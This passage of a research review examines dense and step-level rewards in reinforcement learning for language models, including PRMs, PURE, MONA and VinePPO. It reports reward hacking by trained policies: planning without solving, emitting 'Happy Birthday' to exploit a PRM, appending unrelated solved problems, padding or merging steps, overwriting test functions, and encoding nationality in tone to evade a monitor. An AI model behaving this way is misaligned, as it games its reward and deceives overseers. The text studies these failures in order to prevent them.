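| Plus Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The remedies prevented the collapse, but they improved accuracy only slightly over training with the reward for correct answers alone. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other Qwen models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, Clip and Delta together raised sampling accuracy on MATH by 0.4 to 1.8 points over that baseline. Greedy accuracy rose by less than a point in five models and fell by 0.4 points in the sixth.

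### Planning without solving

Summed step scores can also teach a policy to stop before the difficult part. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) investigated why training with PRMs fails. They trained a PRM on the human step labels in PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models. In one training example, three steps plan a solution and six carry it out, with a mistake in the fifth step.

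| Steps | PRM scores | Return with summed scores | Return with minimum-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three planning steps | 0.97, 0.75, 0.99 | 2.54, 1.57, 0.82 | −0.14, −0.19, −0.23 |
| First solution step | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| First mistake | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| Last four steps | 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32 | −0.54, −1.24, −0.54, −0.32 | −0.21, −0.25, −0.08, −0.05 |

The PRM scores the steps sensibly, but training on the sum of those scores makes all the planning steps more likely and all the solution steps less likely, including the correct one. The policy learned to write the plan and leave out the solution, which raises the total from 2.54 to 2.71. When asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, one trained policy listed seven steps, such as applying "known trigonometric sum identities", without calculating anything.

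The method that Cheng and colleagues propose, called PURE, values a solution by its worst step. Trainers often use the minimum when they select among finished solutions, and PURE brings the same rule into training. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the minimum score as its return, and the steps after it get zero. To fit this into existing code, PURE reweights the scores:

$$r_i = \frac{e^{-c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-c_j/\tau}}\; c_i.$$

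When $\tau$ is small, the lowest score gets almost all the weight. At $\tau = 0.1$, which Cheng and colleagues used in training, the solution with scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 totals 0.636, and adding the empty step raises this only to 0.645. The last column of the table uses $\tau = 1$ for illustration. Training then makes every step of the failed solution less likely, especially the first mistake.

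On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, even when the reward also included correct answers for a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy on five maths tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Runs that used the minimum score stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows average accuracy for each starting model.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
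|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Correct answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM only, minimum-based | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| PRM, plus answers for 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

These numbers come from the best saved checkpoint of each run, so they don't show any later decline. The largest gain is on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the mixed reward beats the answer reward by an average of 5.0 points. But 4.5 of those points come from one test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

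### What the minimum doesn't prevent

With the PRM as the only reward, the policy began exploiting it again at about step 270. The PRM's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. This is the case of the harmless remark in the first table. The PRM scores text from left to right, so its score for a polite phrase can't reflect the fact that no solution follows.

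Taking the minimum therefore changed how each update assigned credit, but an honest attempt at the problem still didn't earn the highest reward. In the nine-step example, the full solution has a minimum of −0.70, while the plan alone has a minimum of 0.75. A policy that searches long enough will still learn to attempt less, because doing so earns a higher reward. Cheng and colleagues saw this exploit in every run that used only the PRM, and they consider it inevitable with this kind of PRM. Adding a reward for correct answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable, because a response like "Happy Birthday" never earns that reward.

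Another failure came from the baseline. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other responses once for every step, so two responses with the same total reward received different advantages if one had more steps. The policy learned to write the whole solution as a single step by leaving out the blank lines that marked new steps. To fix this, they used a baseline for each token, computed with a fixed maximum length so that it doesn't depend on the length of the response.

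Policies can also exploit the reward for a correct final answer. In a run that combined this reward with the PRM's and doubled the PRM's share, the policy began at step 361 to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that ended in the correct answer. The answer check gave them full reward, and training collapsed within five updates. Counting such solutions as wrong didn't help much, because the policy then repeated itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed. The PRM wasn't trained on such text and didn't penalize it either. Although this run used dense rewards, an answer check alone would also accept these solutions.

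### Three exploits of a written judge

Rahman and colleagues found three more exploits with their checker, which writes out its reasons. Each of the several ways they tried to turn its verdicts into rewards led to a different kind of failure.

The first exploit appeared when the reward was only the final verdict. After attempting the problem, the policy added an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one example, the correct answer was that a walk takes 204 minutes. The policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and gave that result too. The checker gave it the maximum reward of 1. Training rewards reached 1 within 50 to 100 steps, while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

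This exploit works only if it fools the judge. The reward was a single number for the finished solution. The exploit also fooled a simpler judge that gave only a final verdict, though that judge's training stayed smooth until about step 400. Rahman and colleagues stopped the exploit by giving zero reward unless the response contained exactly one answer and no text after it.

The second exploit was to split easy work into many steps. Here the reward gave a 40% weight to the fraction of steps marked correct and 60% to the final verdict. If a solution has eight correct steps and two wrong ones, the fraction is 0.80. Splitting each correct step in two raises it to 16 out of 18, or 0.89, without fixing either mistake. One problem took 19 steps early in training and 39 later, because the policy spread simple conversions over several lines.

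The scoring rule causes this exploit even when all the verdicts are right. But step counts also grew under Selective Advantage, which filters each step's credit by its verdict and doesn't reward the fraction of correct steps. That growth depended on the checker's weakness with long text. As solutions grew longer, the checker found fewer of their mistakes, so the filter had little effect.

In the third exploit, the policy merged its whole solution into one step. In a solution with $K$ steps, this reward gave each correct step $1/K$ and each incorrect step $-1/K$. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns 1, while each step of a longer solution earns only a fraction. But the rewards for ten correct steps also add up to 1, so the division alone doesn't favour merging.

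The difference comes from normalisation, which subtracts the average step reward once per step. If a group contains a ten-step solution and a one-step solution, both entirely correct, each earns a total reward of 1, so the average over the 11 steps is about 0.18. Subtracting this at every step leaves the ten-step solution with a total of −0.82 and the one-step solution with +0.82. The step-level baseline in PURE has the same fault. The judge made the problem worse. When it received a solution in one block, it usually marked the first part as correct, and the policy got credit for the whole block.

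### Partial credit in coding

Partial credit should make exploitation more common if scoring parts of a task creates more ways to cheat. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared two rewards for programming problems. The policy earned the first only if its code passed every test case, while the second was proportional to the number of tests passed. The policy could cheat under both by replacing the function that ran the tests.

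Cheating became common slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant. The first cheating response appeared no later, but cheating then took slightly longer to become common. By the end of training, policies trained with and without partial credit cheated about equally often.

Wong and colleagues, who trained with GRPO, suggest that partial credit makes cheating stand out less. Suppose one response in a group of 16 cheats and scores 1, and no honest response passes every test. With all-or-nothing rewards, the honest responses score 0 and the cheating one has an advantage of 3.9. If partial credit gives five honest responses 0, five 0.4 and five 0.8, the advantage falls to 1.6. The cheating response still scores highest, so training still reinforces it, but less strongly.

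This result counts equally against the claim that finer rewards generally encourage exploitation and the claim that they prevent it. However, the experiment doesn't test the timing of rewards, because the partial score depends on the finished program and GRPO applies it equally to every token. The policy also can't increase the score by adding steps, since the number of test cases is fixed.

### Credit that stops at each step

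Dense rewards can also make some exploits less likely if each reward affects only the step that earned it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied exploits that need at least two steps, where no single step earns the reward alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds these exploits because it passes later rewards back to earlier steps. Their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), does not pass later rewards back. An overseer rewards each step for how useful it looks for the rest of the task, and training credits the step with that reward only.

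A step here is a large unit, such as a whole turn in a conversation. The overseer can still consider likely consequences when giving approval, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens later.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that must pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the problem. Suppose thorough tests earn 0.95 and the code then passes 40% of them, while trivial tests earn 0.9 and the code passes them all. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours the trivial tests, which total 1.9 against 1.35. MONA favours the thorough tests because it trains the test-writing step only on the first reward, which is 0.95 for thorough tests and 0.9 for trivial ones.

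The experiment had the same result. With ordinary training, the policy learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more measured reward than the MONA policy but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far back training passed them. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it could otherwise solve most of the problems before training. They acknowledge that this instruction probably affected what the model explored.

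In the second test, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

The ordinarily trained policy avoided the monitor's penalties but still encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but said the same finances needed "careful consideration" when the applicant was English. Changing only the nationality in an application made this policy's decisions much less accurate, which confirms that it used the information. The same change had no effect on the MONA policy, which scored about as well as a policy can without knowing nationality.

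The third test is a grid world in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. An agent trained to look many steps ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both blocks into the hole for double the reward. The MONA agent pushed in only one. When the experimenters added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon produced good results without the exploit.

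#### Approval based on outcomes

The protection disappears if the approval comes from the outcome. In another version of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model finished each episode, and the reward for the copy's decision served as the approval for the summary. The policy again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the tone influenced the copy's decision.

*Math-Shepherd*'s labels depend on outcomes in much the same way, and Farquhar and colleagues specifically exclude such labels from MONA. The risk is smaller in mathematics when the outcome is a match with a known answer than in settings where the policy can influence how others judge the outcome. Delta, which stops later step scores from reaching earlier steps, doesn't protect against this risk either, because it still passes the final reward back to every step.

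#### The cost of short-range credit

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit inside a single step. In the programming test, the policy could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. Smaller steps help the overseer spot such tricks but leave more of the planning to the overseer.

MONA can also reduce performance, because a policy learns a plan only if the overseer can see the value of each step in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder. MONA would probably not have learned that move, because no human overseer would have approved it. They developed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring and correcting exploits was enough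 for those.

### Which exploits come from density?

Dense rewards create an exploit when the reward depends on how the policy divides its work into steps. Padding a solution with extra steps raises the total reward when step rewards are positive and summed, and merging steps raises it when training subtracts a baseline once per step. Splitting steps is a similar exploit, although Rahman and colleagues used the fraction of correct steps in a single score for the whole solution, so counting parts is enough to create this kind of exploit regardless of when the reward arrives. The "Happy Birthday" exploit has a related cause. The PRM scores a step before the rest of the response is available, whereas a judge of the finished response can check whether it contains a solution, and this one didn't.

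Dense rewards that leave every response's total reward unchanged can at most speed up an exploit. If a reward model overrates long answers, potential-based shaping preserves that error, so a signal that helps the policy find good responses sooner may also help it find overlong ones sooner. This follows from the theory, but none of these experiments isolates the effect. The coding comparison can't, because it changed the size of the rewards and not their timing.

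The remaining exploits are also possible with terminal rewards. A policy rewarded only at the end can still append a solved problem, replace the tests or repeat itself before a correct answer. Exploits that take several steps may even be harder to avoid with a terminal reward, because the policy can learn about its early steps only from reward passed back from the end.

Trainers can look for faults in the scoring rule before training begins. They can pad a good solution, split or merge its steps, or cut it short, then calculate the return for each version, much as Gao and colleagues did with their artificial solutions. Faults in the judge are harder to find this way, because the trainers would have to think of the appended matrix problem before the policy produces it.

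## Does denser reward itself make learning faster or better?

A study that adds a dense reward usually changes several things at once. In the Eiffel Tower example, the reward model scored a five-sentence answer with one wrong year 0.3. A trainer could give a reward of 0.06 at the end of each sentence. The policy would get its reward earlier but learn nothing about which sentence was wrong. Rewards of 0.125 for each accurate sentence and −0.2 for the wrong one also add up to 0.3, but they distinguish the wrong sentence from the accurate ones. Adding a bonus of 0.5 for each accurate sentence to the original score would raise the total to 2.3 and could change which answer scores best. If a second model has to check every sentence, that uses compute the trainer could have used to generate more answers.

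The table sorts the main comparisons from earlier sections by when the reward arrives, how much information it gives about individual parts, what it sums to, and how much compute training needs.

| Comparison | Timing | Detail | Total | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues: equal shares or a terminal reward | Changed | Same | Same | Same | Better in dialogue, worse on film reviews |
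| Chan and colleagues: attention weights or equal shares | Similar | Changed | Same | Similar | Much better on film reviews, slightly better in dialogue |
| Cao, Shu and colleagues: a critic's marks or random tokens | Similar | Changed | Similar | Similar | Only the real marks reduced toxicity |
| Zhong and colleagues: rewards on every token or their sum at the end | Changed | Changed | Same | Same | Better on both chat tests |
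| Wu and colleagues: toxicity rewards per sentence or per text | Changed | Changed | Same, apart from a constant | Similar | Less toxic, but other settings differed |
| Wang, Li and colleagues: step scores or one outcome score | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed | 0.8 to 2.4 points more accurate |
| Cui and colleagues: PRIME or outcome reward only | Changed | Changed | Changed | 28% more time per step | 4.1 points more accurate |

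Only the first comparison isolates timing, and Cao, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the same two kinds of task. The next two come close to isolating detail. They suggest that rewarding the right tokens helps, at least in short texts where the score depends on a few words. Moving Zhong and colleagues' rewards to the last token changes both timing and detail, because the policy then receives only their sum. A side experiment with PRIME's reward model changed only the total reward and gained 1.2 points, so the effect of a better objective can be mistaken for that of better credit assignment.

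### Feedback on steps and on answers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, before most of these methods existed. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the school maths problems in GSM8K and measured two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains a wrong step. Human annotators estimated the trace error rate from 200 problems per model.

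Their form of reinforcement learning, expert iteration, used no token rewards. The policy generated 96 candidates, a check or a reward model selected among them, and the policy was then trained to imitate the selected text. An outcome reward model, trained on whether final answers were correct, selected among complete solutions. A process reward model, trained on human step labels, selected the best of 96 candidates for each step before the policy went on to the next. At test time, the policy again generated 96 solutions, and a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

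| Training | Choice at test time | Wrong final answers | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
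| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on answers alone came within two points of training on human solutions in final-answer accuracy, but it left many more faulty steps in solutions that reached the correct answer. However, the process feedback in that comparison was a set of worked solutions rather than a reward. The last two rows compare selecting by step with selecting by solution more directly, and their results are almost identical.

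Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The outcome reward model's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. It had apparently learned to recognise sound reasoning because sound reasoning usually leads to the right answer, though they caution that this may be specific to GSM8K. The process reward model was also unlikely to differ much from the outcome model, because it started from that model's parameters and was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions. The trace error rates are uncertain as well. The 3.8% in the last row could be as low as 0.5% if both annotators had to agree on an error, or as high as 7.1% if one was enough.

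DeepSeek later relied on outcome rewards at a much larger scale to train its reasoning model R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It trained an initial version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The rewards came from fixed rules that checked the format and the result, for example by matching the final answer or running the code. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with supervised training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning, more supervised training, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness.

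According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first of those rounds used GRPO with rules for accuracy, format and consistent language, and no learned reward model. Only the last round used learned preference rewards. The survey presents this order as a precaution, since reasoning skills are fragile at first and a learned reward becomes workable only after they are established.

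R1 is strong evidence that a model can learn long chains of reasoning without rewards for individual steps, but much weaker evidence that such rewards would not have helped. DeepSeek listed process reward models, which score each step, among its unsuccessful attempts. Cheng and colleagues later traced failures of this kind to summing the step scores, which is avoidable.

### Better estimates from the same reward

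A terminal reward can also support finer credit assignment on its own. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces PPO's critic with sampling. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy finishes the solution $K$ times, and the share of correct answers estimates the value of the text so far, as in *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the change in this estimate from the start of that step to the start of the next. *Math-Shepherd* uses its labels to train a reward model, which goes out of date as the policy changes. VinePPO leaves the reward unchanged and draws new samples from the current policy at every update, so its value estimates are correct on average for any $K$.

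The method works because a trainer can restart a language model from any point by feeding it the text up to that point. Few simulated environments allow this, which is one reason earlier reinforcement learning relied on critics.

In one of their examples, a solution finds the lowest or highest point of a parabola in eight steps. The two steps that complete the square have advantages of 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six have 0. Across a sample of competition problems, most steps had an advantage close to zero. But in another example, two routine lines about adding fractions had advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. When each estimate uses nine continuations with even odds of success, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.24, so these advantages could be due to chance.

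#### Where the critic fails

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the errors of PPO's critic against reference values estimated from 256 continuations per step. The critic scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in values. But when they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one little more often than chance for most of training. A critic can explain much of the variance by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, but that doesn't help it compare two steps of the same solution.

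The critic also did worse towards the end of a solution, while the sampled estimates improved. The paper suggests that the critic did worse because later steps are more varied, whereas early ones resemble the training data. Later steps are easier for the sampled estimates because more of the solution is already fixed.

#### Accuracy and cost

The experiments used the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath on GSM8K and MATH. All methods trained on 64 solutions per problem. VinePPO, with nine continuations per step, had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and DPO. Its lead over PPO was wider on MATH. It also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, so it was not just fitting the training problems faster.

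VinePPO does more sampling than PPO for the same number of training solutions. For a ten-step solution, it generates 90 extra continuations, which it uses only to estimate values. The table shows what this extra sampling required on MATH and how much VinePPO saved in reaching PPO's best accuracy.

| Model | Seconds per update, PPO | Seconds per update, VinePPO | Reduction in updates | Reduction in time |
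|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent. For the smaller model, the average update times imply a speedup of about 1.9 times, not 3.0, so its early updates may have been faster than average. Using fewer continuations made each update faster but slowed training overall, with nine continuations giving better accuracy per hour than three or one.

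Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the whole gain over PPO to better value estimates, because they kept PPO's other settings. But the two methods also combine the values differently. Their PPO used $\lambda = 1$, the best setting they found. This setting penalizes a good step for later mistakes even if the critic is exact, as in the two-token example. VinePPO uses only the change in value across the step, so part of its gain may come from excluding what happens afterward. PPO could use the same formula by setting $\lambda$ to 0, but it would then depend entirely on a critic that could hardly rank two steps.

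In the first table's terms, VinePPO keeps the reward's timing and total the same and uses extra compute to get more detail. The extra continuations are also checked against the answer key, so VinePPO uses many more graded answers than PPO does.

### Segments and uncertain tokens

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the compute needed by estimating values at fewer points. Its method for short solutions, SPO-chain, first identifies cutpoints, the tokens to which the policy gave a probability below some threshold. Between cutpoints the text is nearly predetermined, so its value can hardly change and sampling there would waste compute. Each segment contains five cutpoints, whatever its length in tokens, and the method estimates the value at each segment boundary from nine sampled continuations.

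SPO-chain also applies a mask so that only the low-probability tokens in a segment receive the segment's advantage. If a segment contains "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" and only the year has low probability, training adjusts the probability of the year but not of the other words.

On GSM8K with RhoMath, SPO-chain was more accurate than VinePPO and spent less time generating text.

| Method | Without mask | With mask |
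|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Adding the mask alone to GRPO closed 7.9 of the 11.0 points between it and SPO-chain. The mask needs no continuations and uses only the policy's own probabilities, with no information about which part of a solution was right. Guo and colleagues suggest that it directs credit to the tokens that matter and reduces overfitting, since GRPO's solutions became less varied during training while its accuracy on new problems levelled off. When both methods use the mask, the sampled advantages add the remaining 3.1 points. Someone who compared SPO-chain only with ordinary GRPO would attribute the whole gain to segment estimates, although the mask produces most of it with much less computation.

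Very fine credit added little. Segments with two cutpoints did only slightly better than segments with five, though segments with a hundred did much worse. Dividing the text by cutpoints also worked better than dividing it at line breaks or into segments of equal length, even though it used the fewest samples.

#### A tree for long solutions

SPO-tree, the version for long solutions, also trains on the text it samples to estimate values. The policy writes six openings for a problem, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, for 216 complete solutions. A segment's value is the average score of the solutions below it in the tree, and its advantage is that value minus the average for the alternatives from the same point. Because solutions share their early segments, the policy generates fewer tokens. If solutions have 120 tokens and the first two segments have 30 each,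 the tree takes 14,220 tokens, compared with 25,920 for 216 separate solutions.

Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH, limiting its output to 2,000 tokens at first and 4,000 later. In the first stage, SPO-tree stayed ahead of GRPO when compared at equal training time. The table shows accuracy on 500 test problems for three length limits. DeepScaleR, a separate project, trained the same starting model with GRPO on more data and with limits of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens.

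| Limit at test time | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% | 53.8% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% | 74.4% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% | 87.8% |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO falls from 11.6 points to 0.8, or four problems, as the limit rises. SPO-tree evidently helped mainly by getting the model to finish within a tight limit. Guo and colleagues suggest that more precise credit taught the model to reach answers more directly. This is useful because shorter solutions take less compute to generate, but the model could solve few problems that it could not already solve with a higher limit. DeepScaleR did best with a generous limit, although it gave every token in a solution the same credit.

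### Do outcome labels need more data?

These experiments leave open whether outcome feedback is harder to learn from in principle. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* approaches the question with a simple procedure for turning totals into step rewards. Suppose a dataset contains $n$ responses of $H$ steps each, with a total score $R_i$ for response $i$, and that each total is the sum of hidden step rewards. The learner picks the reward function whose predictions best add up to the totals:

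$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i, a_h^i) - R_i\Big)^2.$$

It can then pass $\hat r$ to any algorithm that needs step rewards. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true expected total and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected total under the fitted rewards. Except with probability $\delta$, and apart from a constant factor, the theorem guarantees

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

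where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ compares the policy with the one that produced the data. It is the largest ratio between how often the two take a given action in a given state. Learning from true step rewards also requires data in proportion to this coefficient in the worst case. Outcome labels therefore raise the requirement by at most a power of $H$.

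The result is surprising because errors can cancel: the fitted reward could be 1 too high at an early step and 1 too low at a later one and still match the total. The proof relies on states that trajectories in the data reach by many routes and leave by many others. If the errors before such a state differed between routes, no fixed error afterwards could cancel all of them, and some totals would be wrong.

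#### The assumption that text breaks

In text, no two routes lead to the same state, because the state contains every earlier token. Suppose a response consists of ten choices between two tokens, the data come from random choices, and the target policy always picks the first token. If the state did not record earlier choices, the coefficient would be 2, since the target policy makes each choice twice as often as the data do. Because the state does record them, the target policy's final state appears in only one of 1,024 random responses, so the coefficient is 1,024, and it doubles with each further choice. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* acknowledges this when it discusses DPO for language models.

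The same coefficient also limits learning from step rewards, so the theorem's comparison still holds for text, but both guarantees may be too weak to use. Starting from a model that already writes plausible responses helps, because the target policy is then much closer to the data.

Two other assumptions matter in practice. The true reward function must be among the candidates, and a fixed policy must have collected all the data in advance. PPO and GRPO don't meet the second assumption because they generate new responses as they learn. The error bound also grows with $H^{3/2}$, so keeping it constant requires the amount of data to grow with $H^3$. Responses ten times as long may require up to 1,000 times as much data, though the actual amount could be far lower.

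The theorem also measures learning speed by the number of responses rather than the number of updates. It assumes a learner that finds the best-fitting reward function exactly and then optimises the policy well. A dense reward can still speed up PPO, which takes small steps and depends on an inaccurate critic. The ablations in Reinforced Token Optimization suggest this kind of benefit.

The paper also analyses rewards estimated from sampled continuations. Rewarding each step with its advantage under any fixed policy leaves the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping would predict, but rewarding each step with the chance of success after it can change the best policy. In one constructed task whose total reward ranges from 0 to 1, the policy that maximises these step rewards falls at least 1/3 short of the best. Summing soft labels can also change which policy is best.

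### How well do the studies control their comparisons?

Zhang audited the full text of 42 papers that propose credit assignment methods for language models, including RED, SCAR, VinePPO and segment policy optimization.

| What the papers report | Papers, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with credit for the whole response or task | 40 |
| A test that removes or replaces the credit method | 39 |
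| The same model, data and budget for both sides | 19 |
| A figure for the method's extra cost | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly all the papers include a baseline and an ablation, but fewer than half fully match the conditions for the method and the baseline, and another 21 match them in part. This is a serious gap when a method's extra compute goes mainly to sampling, because the baseline could have used that compute to train on more responses.

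Repeated training runs are rarest among the papers on reasoning, which supply most of this report's evidence. Only 1 of those 15 papers repeated its training runs, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents. Seven papers repeated only the evaluation. Kazemnejad and colleagues, for example, averaged each accuracy over 16 rounds of testing, which evens out chance differences in the sampled answers but doesn't show whether the training run itself happened to go well. Many of the gains in earlier sections are between one and three points, and without repeated runs it is hard to know how many would recur.

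Zhang does not rank the methods because they differ in models, data, budgets and tests. The 42 papers are also not a random sample, and a paper that omits a figure may still have a sound method.

### Response length

For a fixed amount of compute, a trainer can generate many responses and assign credit crudely, or generate fewer and assign it precisely. Zhang found no paper that shows which is better, but conjectures that precise credit helps more as responses get longer, because uniform credit gives pivotal choices and trivial ones the same advantage, and long responses contain more trivial choices.

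Some evidence suggests that denser credit helps more with longer responses, but it isn't strong. In Chan and colleagues' length sweep, training with a terminal reward failed more often on longer film reviews, although splitting the reward equally across tokens fixed this without identifying any important words. VinePPO's wider lead on MATH than on GSM8K also fits, but MATH problems are harder as well as longer. R1 is a large counterexample, because DeepSeek trained its reasoning with uniform credit and Zhang reports that its solutions to AIME problems average about 23,000 tokens.

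Precise credit also requires more computation as solutions get longer. Suppose a trainer samples nine continuations every 50 tokens, each about as long as the rest of the solution. A 500-token solution then requires about 25,000 extra tokens, or 50 times its own length. A 10,000-token solution requires about 9 million, or 900 times its length, because there are more points to sample from and each continuation is longer. With large batches, time increases much less than the number of tokens, but Guo and colleagues still considered VinePPO impractical for long reasoning and left it out of those experiments. Their tree avoids the problem by always using three segments, but this makes its credit coarser as solutions get longer.

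Agents that browse the web or write software have the longest sequences. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Sampling continuations is harder for these agents because feeding the text back to the model does not restore the files, web pages or programs that the agent has changed. Resetting a browser session or a container for running code can take seconds to minutes, and sampling nine continuations at every turn would require hundreds of resets per task.
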